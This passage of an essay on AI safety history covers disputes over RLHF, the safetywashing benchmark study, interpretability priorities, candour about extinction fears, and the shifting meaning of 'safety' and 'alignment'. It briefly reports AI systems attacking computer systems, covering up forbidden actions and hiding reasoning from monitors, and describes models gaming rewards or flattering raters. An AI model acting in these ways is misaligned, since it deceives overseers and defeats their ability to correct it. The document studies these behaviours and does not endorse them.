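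As for the downside, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period, which might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT astonished people mainly because they had not noticed how good language models had become, and because OpenAI had made one easy for anyone to talk to.

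Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where the essay appeared, replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano was willing to accept that figure once Habryka explained that it was 2 to 5 per cent of total AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year.

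Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the result. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his estimate implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF itself. Even the highest of these guesses is only a few months. Habryka worried more that additional companies had joined the race, which would make regulation harder, and estimates in weeks don't measure that.

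The factual dispute was about how much better RLHF is than imitation. Ouyang and colleagues had found that, 73 per cent of the time, their contractors preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to a model of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations. That is a real advantage, but the contractors still chose the simpler model's answer more than a quarter of the time. Christiano said that comparisons of two later OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, also showed a modest improvement.

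These comparisons measure typical answers, but a company may decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst ones. Habryka pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained Sydney without RLHF, and he called it "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney is a single case with an uncertain history, but if RLHF mainly prevents embarrassing answers, it could matter a great deal commercially while improving the average answer only a little.

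Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and the earlier research on human ratings supports him. A commenter objected that safety researchers either achieved nothing, because others would have done the same work, or are to blame for the acceleration, because others would not have. Christiano answered that the main effect anyone has in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. Doing RLHF early brought forward both the benefit and the harm, so one has to compare their sizes.

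Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well on GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but his estimate of the necessary size was too low by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked on smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. He also thought the strongest argument for actual harm was that people worried about safety had helped train large language models at all, with or without RLHF.

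Withholding useful research also has drawbacks. Christiano thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then advanced more abruptly once they realized what it could do. A collective decision not to rush at that point would be better still, as one commenter suggested, but a single research team can decide only what it publishes.

### Faults that people cannot see

Critics also objected that RLHF hides problems. A person who compares two answers can reward only what they notice. Suppose a contractor reads two summaries of a long report and prefers the smoother one, without checking a claim in it that is false. The reward model raises that summary's score, and the language model learns to write more like it. More comparisons of the same kind would make this worse, since they would all contain the same mistake.

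Easily noticed failures are less worrying than failures that look like good work, which can reach customers. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* gives an example of an obvious failure, retelling Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for cheerful text. Text about weddings scored as the most cheerful, so the model turned whatever it was given into a description of a wedding party.

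In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano agreed that some things look fine but are actually bad, but he did not think avoiding RLHF would help. Researchers can still train models without it. They can also create realistic examples of the failure to study by letting a model mislead deliberately weak judges and having stronger judges check the results. He expected that without RLHF, engineers would cover up the obvious faults with other quick fixes, and he thought it far too optimistic to expect superficial problems to force anyone to find deep solutions.

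One commenter thought RLHF was itself dangerous, because a model that only imitates human writing stays close to the ordinary world its text came from, and training it for reward pulls it away. Christiano replied that nearly all the changes people complained about also appeared in models that had learned from human demonstrations, without any reward. He worried more about systems that take whatever actions earn a high reward, including actions that disempower people. RLHF also selects for high reward, so his worry still applies to it in more capable systems.

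Christiano wrote that researchers should have an argument that their work addresses an important failure, and he rejected a "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. Researchers still need a way to tell which improvements to RLHF also advance alignment.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to use measurements to distinguish progress in safety from gains in general ability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in general ability as an advance in safety. Dan Hendrycks suggested the study and helped write it. His earlier plan for the field relied on benchmarks and asked researchers to show that their safety methods did not simply make AI more capable.

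Ren and colleagues gave 26 chatbots 12 tests of general ability, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the results into a single capabilities score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and minus 100 per cent if they are reversed. With four models, it is 80 per cent if the only difference is that two neighbours swap places.

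In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
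| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Is as confident as it should be | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

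For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. A company could improve its scores on those just by training a bigger model. They included ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create, and QuALITY, which researchers had used in experiments on scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

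Ren and colleagues gave three explanations for safetywashing. People tend to count research as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. Companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe ordinary research in terms that will appeal to funders. All three tendencies grow stronger as safety becomes more respectable, which is what the engineering framing was meant to achieve. Ren and colleagues showed that the benchmarks can be misused in this way, but they did not measure how often researchers or companies do so on purpose.

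The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for RLHF, because these benchmarks test roughly what RLHF trains a model to do. Ren and colleagues inferred that benchmarks of alignment with human preferences mostly measure general ability. This goes a little too far, because their main comparison covered models that companies had already trained as chatbots, so it could show little about what that training had added. People had also preferred InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times its size, which general ability alone cannot explain. But people might prefer a model because it is more helpful, which does not necessarily make it safer.

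Ren and colleagues found almost the same sycophancy correlation, minus 65.6 per cent, in base models, which had not had chatbot training, so something other than RLHF must explain much of the pattern. The sycophancy result therefore gives less support than it first seems to the critics who said that RLHF hides faults, although human judges may well reward flattery.

The study also bears on Amodei's claim that companies invest too little in safety. If a safety property improves whenever a model becomes more capable, companies will pay for it without being asked. Ren and colleagues therefore advised safety researchers to move to problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. By their measurements, these include flattery and dangerous knowledge, but not repeating common misconceptions.

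### Looking inside models for a nearer payoff

In 2017, Amodei gave transparency as one of his two main examples of research that companies would neglect because its largest benefits come late. He later co-founded Anthropic, which set up a team to study the inside of neural networks. For years the team mainly aimed to understand fully how a model works, by breaking it into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts combine to produce behaviour.

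*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now concentrated on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, described that change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. That approach is close to what Amodei had told Kaufman safety research should be.

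Amodei's argument about markets predicts that a company will turn from long-term to short-term research, but Lindsey gives safety reasons for doing so. Claude and other systems had already misbehaved in serious ways, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" at the time, but its written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide because newer models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic had found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

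This problem grows worse as models become more capable, so it is the kind Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to work on. Studying it also helps a company that has to explain to its customers why its product attacked somebody. When Amodei made his argument in 2017, the dangerous faults he had in mind were still mostly in the future, as were most of the benefits of studying them. By 2026 some of those faults had appeared in products, and companies had their own reason to fund the research. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, but its main aim is no longer a complete account of how they work.

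## Is it honest, and is it wise, to hold back the larger fear when recruiting scientists?

Amodei wanted safety research to be worth doing even for someone who never thinks about the long term. A researcher can therefore spend years on it without learning that the colleague who suggested the topic fears an AI catastrophe. Some people who share that fear call this silence lying. Others think it is honest but unwise, and some defend it as both honest and wise.

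### Lying, omission, emphasis and doubt

Suppose four researchers each give a talk about the robot that breaks vases.

| What the speaker is doing | What the speaker believes about extinction | What the speaker says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | It is a serious possibility | "Nobody who builds these systems worries about that" |
| Omitting a belief | It is a serious possibility | Nothing |
| Choosing an emphasis | It is a serious possibility | One plain sentence, then back to the vases |
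| Sincerely doubting | It is very unlikely | Nothing |

An audience can't tell whether a speaker is hiding the larger fear or doesn't have it, because the talk would be the same either way. Critics of deliberately holding back the fear tend to assume that a speaker who doesn't mention it is hiding something, and defenders often reply that the speaker disagrees with the critics about the danger.

The harshest critics are Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two AI entrepreneurs who want all work towards AGI to stop. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they argued that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention. They were writing about policy. They said they had met many people who privately thought AGI work should stop but publicly praised the milder safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, because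 they thought a halt was politically impossible.

The first reader to reply objected that this might be misleading, or even dishonest, but wasn't what most people call a lie. Someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, as long as they don't misstate what they would prefer. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour reported a related defence, that witnesses in court wouldn't need to swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth if leaving things out were already lying. Alfour thought this the worst of the replies. It is a fair point about the meaning of "lie", but it doesn't settle whether a scientist who recruits other scientists owes them the whole truth.

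Nobody can meet that standard all the time. As *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out, even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good and leave out their most embarrassing secrets. So selecting what to say can't be wrong in itself. The more useful part of Leahy and Alfour's definition concerns whether the speaker could have foreseen that listeners would end up believing something false.

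Whether it is honest to hold back the larger fear depends on what listeners expect. People at a conference talk about keeping robots from knocking over vases don't expect a forecast for humanity, so leaving it out misleads few of them. But a student who asks the speaker, "Why do you work on this?" and hears only about vases will probably form a false belief about the speaker's motives, and may choose a career partly because of it. Leaving out the fear is much harder to defend in that conversation, even if everything the speaker says is true.

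### Were the 2016 authors candid?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more open about its choice of emphasis than its critics might expect. In their opening paragraph, Amodei and colleagues mention concerns about the "longer-term implications of powerful AI". They also say they are setting the superintelligence scenario aside and tell readers where to read about it.

They did not say whether they believed the scenario, but they wrote that AI was "likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". A reader could easily have concluded that they had no such fears.

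In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that an AGI could in principle destroy humanity, though he did not think it likely. He wanted people to take the possibility seriously "at the very least as a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. He rejected the views that destruction was "the default outcome" and that avoiding it would require solving "some incredibly hard math problem".

If Amodei already thought this in 2016, then "overwhelmingly beneficial" was sincere. But an unlikely event can still be important. Amodei gave no number, but a 1 per cent chance of killing the 7.5 billion people then alive would amount to 75 million expected deaths. So he sincerely doubted MIRI's version of the scenario, but he and his co-authors left out of the paper a smaller fear he did have.

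Amodei's choice of audience also matters, because a machine learning researcher who read only the paper would not have learned what he told Wiblin. Wiblin's podcast was for people looking for a career that would do good, many of whom had probably already heard about AI risk. Amodei was also speaking for himself, so his remarks don't show what his five co-authors believed, although the paper cites the essay in which Steinhardt discussed global catastrophe.

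Leahy and Alfour's own test supports a defence of the paper, because plain words can also mislead people predictably. If most machine learning researchers took AI safety to be about evil robots, as Amodei thought, a sentence about extinction would have misled many of them about what the authors feared. But a careful paragraph could have prevented the misunderstanding, and Steinhardt had already written several. The risk of misunderstanding is a better reason for avoiding a few alarming words than for leaving out the subject.

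Dan Hendrycks's 2021 paper is a clearer case of omission. He told a newsletter's subscribers why the paper left existential risk implicit, but most readers of the paper had no reason to know about that explanation.

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (2026), a researcher on catastrophic risks, admitted that he had written about "global catastrophes" when he meant human extinction. He described members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, doing the same. This is closer to deception, because the writer can foresee that readers who take the phrase literally will imagine a disaster that most people survive.

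### Reasons to keep quiet

The usual argument for reticence is that credibility is limited. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI's communications manager wrote that well-meaning people kept advising the organization to hoard "status and credibility points" and not spend any on being weird. MIRI rejected this advice, but it makes good sense for a scientist. Colleagues trust a researcher because of results they can check. If they hear a forecast of extinction, which they can't check, and find it absurd, they may stop reading the researcher's papers.

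Early ridicule may also do lasting damage. If students avoid a subject because people laugh at it, few papers appear, and the lack of papers then seems to confirm that the subject isn't serious. Yampolskiy collected several dozen insults aimed at people who worry about AI, including "AI weenies", "paranoid" and "technopanic". But many of the most colourful come from one talk by a web developer, and we can't tell from a list of insults how many students changed their plans because of them.

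The best argument for holding back the larger fear is the one behind the Puerto Rico conference, that people can share technical work without agreeing about the future. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can run the same tests as one who puts it at one in two. This argument doesn't depend on any theory about how audiences react, but it covers only projects that both engineers would find worthwhile. If a project makes sense only when catastrophe is fairly likely, someone has to explain why it is worth doing.

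Luke Muehlhauser, who left MIRI for the funder Open Philanthropy, has defended quiet work from experience. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years. His examples include export controls on chips, the European Union's draft code of practice for AI, and some technical research. He thought public argument might be necessary but was only a small part of the work. He also conceded that writings about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier, so at least some of them first learned of the danger because someone else described it openly.

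Manheim gives an example of a drastic demand hurting a moderate one. In 2020 some American activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police", partly hoping it would make smaller reforms look reasonable by comparison. Their opponents attached it to every Democratic candidate, and moderate politicians spent two years distancing themselves from it. Manheim says the slogan was unpopular even among Black voters who supported the policies behind it. He meant this as a warning against trying to steer public opinion, but someone who wants to discuss reward hacking without mentioning extinction could also cite it.

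### Musk's demon and Hawking's essay

The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can state in public without seeming absurd. In *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* (2017), a chapter on why societies get stuck, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that bluntness can widen this range when caution can't. He claimed that Elon Musk ended the public silence about AGI in 2014 with a tweet about Bostrom's book and an offhand remark about "summoning the demon", something Stephen Hawking's careful essay on AI had not done.

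Yudkowsky's explanation is that Hawking seemed to be trying hard to sound sober, which signalled that a person could easily embarrass himself on this subject. Musk did not seem worried about embarrassment. In Yudkowsky's telling, journalists rushed to report a blunder, but nobody joined in.

This is a plausible reading of one episode, with no comparison case. Musk and Hawking differed in more than tone, and since Musk's tweet was about *Superintelligence*, the book may also have contributed. More importantly for recruitment, machine learning researchers did join in. Andrew Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars four months after Musk's speech, and others complained about celebrities and Terminators. Musk got the public talking about the subject, but he seems to have made it more embarrassing for researchers, at least for a while.

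MIRI's 2024 strategy gives three reasons for speaking bluntly. Many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public, so nobody else is stating it plainly. Audiences know when someone is manipulating them. And MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, which they won't do unless they understand that such AI could kill everyone.

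The last of these, which MIRI thought probably the most important, hardly applies to recruiting scientists. Persuading a researcher to run an experiment on side effects is much easier than persuading a government to close an industry. MIRI's main audience is policymakers, and it doesn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts. The claim that nobody else is speaking bluntly is a reason for some organisations to do so, but not for everyone to. MIRI's claim about private agreement comes from its own conversations, and outsiders can't check it.

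The following year, MIRI's Nate Soares made a broader appeal in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged people to say what they actually believe, because listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it accordingly. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much greater worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps within three years. Soares chose which dinners to describe and could not share their details.

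He also gave rough numbers from his search for people to endorse a book he had written with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares was open about how he had selected this evidence. Famous strangers mostly didn't answer, and he didn't hear back from everyone else he hoped for. He also said: "Most people who work in AI declined to comment." A recruiter of scientists needs to reach those people. Their silence doesn't prove that bluntness fails with them, since some may have agreed but feared for their jobs, but the encouraging results came from other professions.

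Soares told another story about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. They were not, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend who had helped to write it concluded that it should have been milder still. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He thought it even looked suspicious, because people who expect everyone to die would usually ask for more than annual reports. He admitted that the evidence didn't settle anything. A veto is about as likely under either theory.

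Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of what someone says, not the tone, and he judges that content by whether it matches what the speaker believes. He considered it cowardly to talk of "tail risks" if the speaker believes the danger is substantial. Amodei was apparently stating his real opinion when he used the same phrase in 2017, so he was being candid by Soares's standard.

Even readers who agreed with Soares wanted to limit his advice. One wrote that a person can speak without shame and still hold a milder position, for example that the danger is real and society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a contested claim as obvious, because listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots and keep their real objections to themselves. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe.

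### What colleagues infer from silence

Honest, well-meaning people can each have a good reason to keep quiet about the larger fear. But if everyone who worries speaks only of small faults, observers will conclude that nobody worries about anything larger, which is another argument for stating the fear plainly.

Suppose 40 out of 100 safety researchers fear catastrophe, and all 100 give talks that mention only small faults. A newcomer who attends one of them starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that the speaker is worried. How far the newcomer should change this estimate depends on *m*, the chance that a worried speaker would have mentioned the fear. By Bayes' rule,

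P(worried, given silence) = 0.4(1 − *m*) / [0.4(1 − *m*) + 0.6]

| Newcomer's guess at *m* | Newcomer's estimate after the talk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 0% | 40% |

People usually expect scientists who think their field might kill everyone to say so. A newcomer might naturally guess that 90 per cent of worried speakers would mention catastrophe in their talks. If 40 of 100 speakers were worried, the newcomer would then expect about 36 to mention it. If those 40 all keep quiet, a newcomer who attends all 100 talks will wrongly conclude that hardly anyone in the field is worried.

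The error then reinforces itself. A newcomer who is privately worried feels alone. Talk of AGI sounds like science fiction, colleagues may hear it as an attack on their work, and few scientists are used to asking whether a line of research should go ahead at all. So the newcomer keeps quiet too, and the next newcomer hears 101 talks that don't mention the worry. This is how the postdoctoral researcher and the professor in the Asilomar story came to hide the same interest from each other.

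Yudkowsky compares such situations to investors who believe that successful founders have red hair. An early investor may think hair colour is irrelevant, but a start-up fails if later investors won't fund it. If the early investor expects them to insist on red hair, it makes sense to turn down a blonde founder. All the investors can therefore follow the rule even if each privately thinks it is silly.

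Small differences can decide whether such a silence breaks. Suppose a department has ten worried researchers. One will speak regardless, another will speak after one colleague has, a third after two, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the boldest instead waits for one colleague to go first, nobody speaks, although the department is just as worried. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happened with gay marriage in America, where opinion changed slowly for years and politicians then changed their public positions very quickly.

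Leahy and Alfour say other people's silence hurt them. When they called for a halt to AGI, people repeatedly told them that most of the AI safety field disagreed, but they believed that many in it privately agreed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he often heard from AI researchers who were worried about AGI but "don't dare say anything like that aloud". Both reports are anecdotes. Secretly worried people are more likely than others to confide in Yudkowsky, so he is badly placed to judge how common they are.

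The signalling argument fails if observers know that people are holding back. In the last row of the table, the newcomer expects that no worried speaker will admit to being worried, and so learns nothing from silence. Holding back still does harm in that case, because the newcomer also can't believe people who say they aren't worried.

The charge of dishonesty also fails if silence gives listeners the right impression. Most machine learning researchers in 2016 did not fear a catastrophe from AI, so a newcomer who inferred this from their talks was right.

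A few prominent people can also correct the impression that no one is worried, even if most researchers stay quiet. By 2016 Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and MIRI had all spoken, so it was clear that some people worried. But a researcher could still have thought that no one who built machine learning systems did. A sentence from researchers at Google and OpenAI might have corrected that belief in a way Musk couldn't, so the argument for speaking up is especially strong for insiders like Amodei and his co-authors. If Amodei's views are any guide, though, they could honestly have reported only that some of them saw a small chance of disaster, which would have changed fewer minds than the prediction MIRI wanted people to hear.

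Finally, a speaker who admits to the fear may lose the credibility that made the admission valuable. Listeners may decide that the engineer they took seriously was a crank all along, and go on believing that no serious engineers are worried. The formula doesn't predict how listeners will respond, so someone has to find out.

### Predicting how an audience will react

Several 2026 contributions discussed whether anyone can predict such responses. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argued that AI policy organisations worry about respectability because they think their problem is persuading people. He thought the problem was instead that most ordinary people and policymakers had never heard of the risk of extinction from AI. Machine learning researchers in 2015 had heard of it and were tired of hearing about it. But if Amodei was right that they mostly had malevolent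 robots in mind, many had heard only a caricature of the argument, so Alfour's diagnosis partly fits them too.

Manheim argued more generally against strategic reticence. People who stay silent until the time is right need to predict how listeners, their opponents, the press and institutions will all react to one another, and he thinks nobody can. Events can't prove them wrong either, because they can always say that the time has not come yet. In his account, effective altruists discussed this strategy openly among themselves for years and softened their public language. Then a leap in the technology got the public interested in AI almost overnight. People outside the movement began to talk about extinction without the preparation that was supposed to be necessary, while the movement's own public position was still milder than its members' beliefs.

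Manheim was careful about how much this proves. He thought most of the credibility the movement built in those years had helped, and he acknowledged that a change in opinion is easy to explain afterwards. The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky's story about Musk. It also applies to anyone who speaks bluntly to shift the Overton window, since that too requires predicting how others will react.

He argues for stating beliefs plainly because it draws useful criticism, showing people which objections keep coming up and which parts of their beliefs are wrong. This should appeal to anyone who shares Amodei's distrust of untested reasoning. Machine learning researchers were well placed to find mistakes in the argument for catastrophe, but they could not do so if the people who believed it talked to them only about problems like a robot knocking over a vase.

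Manheim allowed that holding back can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of causes is short, an institution supports the effort, and results come back quickly enough to correct mistakes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fits these conditions well if it was meant to get researchers working on five problems. It was written for one profession, it had Google and OpenAI behind it, and its authors could see within months whether people liked it. It fits much less well if it was also meant to prepare a field for catastrophic risk years later, because that outcome depends on what thousands of people come to believe, and there was no quick way to check it.

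A commenter on *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* doubted that anyone could reliably tell strategic speech from sincere speech. Some people who said "Defund the Police" meant it literally and would have felt dishonest asking for less. Listeners tend to think a claim is sincere if they agree with it and tactical if they don't. The commenter suggested arguing about the claim itself.

That April, Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, proposed a way to judge candour without guessing at motives. He had accused Amodei, who was by then running Anthropic, and some people associated with Open Philanthropy of playing down the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Amodei had publicly put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and argued that Amodei had not called the situation hopeless because he did not believe it was. Bensinger conceded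 that his first post had been sloppy, but he did not accept that a frightening quotation settles the matter. He wanted to judge speakers by what their statements convey on average, giving more weight to the statements they try to make more visible. Amodei had given his figure on stage because somebody asked, and the front page of Anthropic's website carried no such warning.

Bensinger also objected to Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", and that it might be best to approach them through more imminent risks, as practice. This is close to the reasoning behind the 2016 paper. But Bensinger pointed out that Amodei expected very powerful AI soon, so "distant" would mislead lawmakers about his own forecast.

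This standard suits a company that addresses the public, but it is too strict for a technical paper. Nearly everything scientists publish is about something other than their greatest fear, and readers know this. Amodei does worse under this standard than under a search for lies if we consider everything he said in 2016 and 2017, because his widely read paper left out what he later said on a careers podcast. But it would be unfair to judge those years by the 25 per cent figure, which he gave much later. He may have become more worried in between, and "really, really badly" need not mean extinction.

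Manheim suggested that people who still decide to keep quiet should not lie, and should tell others that there is something they won't discuss. A recruiter who did this could keep the conversation on problems like robots breaking vases, and a curious student would at least know there was more to ask about.

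## Did treating safety as ordinary engineering dilute the concern about catastrophe?

The concern about catastrophe is diluted if "AI safety" widens until most work under that name no longer bears on catastrophic risk. A researcher who hears only about the robot and the vase may study mislabelled photographs or misread stop signs, and can truthfully call that AI safety. If enough researchers do the same, people who hear the phrase will have less reason to think of extinction.

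### Share and total

The amount of safety work relevant to catastrophe can rise even as its share of all safety work falls. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on AI safety in one year, and 60 of them are relevant to catastrophic risk. The last two rows of the table show two ways the field might look ten years later.

| Hypothetical field | Safety papers | Papers bearing on catastrophe | Share |
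|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Newcomers add to the original work | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Newcomers crowd out the original work | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The share of papers useful to people who fear catastrophe can fall whether newcomers add to the original work or displace it. Those people have two and a half times as many useful papers as before in the first case, though these are harder to find, and a third fewer in the second.

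A low share of work on catastrophe can still do harm when people use the word "safety" to decide where money goes. A foundation that spread $10 million evenly over all the safety papers at the start would give $6 million to work on catastrophe. At a share of 15 per cent it would give $1.5 million, and it would need $40 million to give as much as before. The label can also mislead when it is applied to benchmarks. The "safetywashing" study found that around half of safety benchmarks largely measured general ability.

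A rise in the number of papers on catastrophe doesn't show whether the concern was diluted. If the total rose to 150, but worried researchers would have written 250 without the wider field to distract them, there was still a net loss of work on catastrophe. We can't measure that loss because we don't know how many papers they would have written.

It is also hard to say which papers belong in the third column, because a paper's subject is only a rough guide to whether it bears on catastrophe. In their report on extinction, Critch and Krueger said that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten human existence, but that a fix for a self-driving car could matter later if it also worked on stronger systems. They said the same of fairness and accountability, which many people do not count as safety at all. A powerful AI system that nobody could hold to account could endanger the public,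 as a badly governed institution can.

### A word and its replacements

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), an insider's history of the field's names, David Krueger says he thinks people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable, by broadening it to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He gives "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. That paper's definition, "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, covers both a broken vase and human extinction.

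Krueger calls the effort partly successful. He saw one result when he became a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, described his own work as AI safety but did not accept the label "AI existential safety". Krueger says people had popularised the longer label to fight "exactly this dilution".

Other researchers had switched to the word "alignment". Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that the term was by then more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he explains that people coined it for the hard technical problem of building an AI that its owners could trust not to act against them. Most AI researchers ignored that problem or thought it silly to talk about a machine's intentions.

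GPT-3 changed their minds. The best way to get the French for "apple" out of it was to type a short list of fruits in both languages and leave the last French word blank. Training it to follow instructions made it a product that anyone could use. Researchers started calling this alignment, meaning "getting LLMs [large language models] to do what we want". Krueger had used the word to mean getting them to *want* to do it. A model can fail to do what people want because it lacks the knowledge, and a model that wants something else can behave well as long as that suits it. He thinks the looser uses of the word all tend to make the situation seem better than it is. For instance, when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to its own staff, and it has no proof that the model is.

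Nate Soares of MIRI anticipated this dilution before ChatGPT was released. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022), he wrote that he preferred the term "alignment" but that it was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill", and that he might soon need another word. He also adopted Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard for a safe AGI, that using it carries at most a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Bridge engineers don't use "safe" that way. People who used the same terms after 2015 were not necessarily discussing the same thing.

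One contributor to *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* denied that outsiders had corrupted a clear term. The contributor thought the community had defined its own words badly and had smuggled "complicated empirical claims" into the definitions. The same writer was content with "AI existential safety" as a term for the larger danger, and had some sympathy for "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for preventing an AI from deliberately killing everybody.

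A sceptical professor could put "safety" on a grant application because the word committed nobody to a view about extinction. For the same reason, its meaning widened to include topics such as self-driving cars. "Notkilleveryoneism" would be hard to stretch that far, but only people already worried about extinction could use it, so it would do little to recruit anyone else.

The preferred terms have since changed again. Anima International's *Don't call it AI alignment* proposes going back from "alignment" to "AI safety", arguing that what matters is keeping humanity in control. Krueger reports that "AI safety" has again become shorthand for existential safety, and that a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Some organisations have turned to "AI security" instead, which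 Krueger attributes to attacks on "safety" by the Trump administration and technology interests, who tied it to "wokeness".

Krueger is recalling events he took part in, but an outside description supports him on one point. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with two neighbouring fields, fair machine learning and the study of machines that work alongside people. Five years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", they still wrote that AI safety had formed around fears that AI could endanger humanity and escape its makers' control. They also advised readers not to take the fields' names too seriously, since researchers in all three wanted systems that were safe, fair and able to work without constant supervision. So "safety" had taken on a broader meaning for some of the people doing the research, while others still associated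 it with the original fear.

### What 383 papers were about

Counting papers shows what the field contains better than arguing over its name does. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the literature by fixed rules and classified what they found. They searched two large databases, mainly of peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Following references from 11 influential papers added 117 more. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

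They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as training a program to classify pictures when some of the examples are labeled wrong. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior" and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with studies of machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction.

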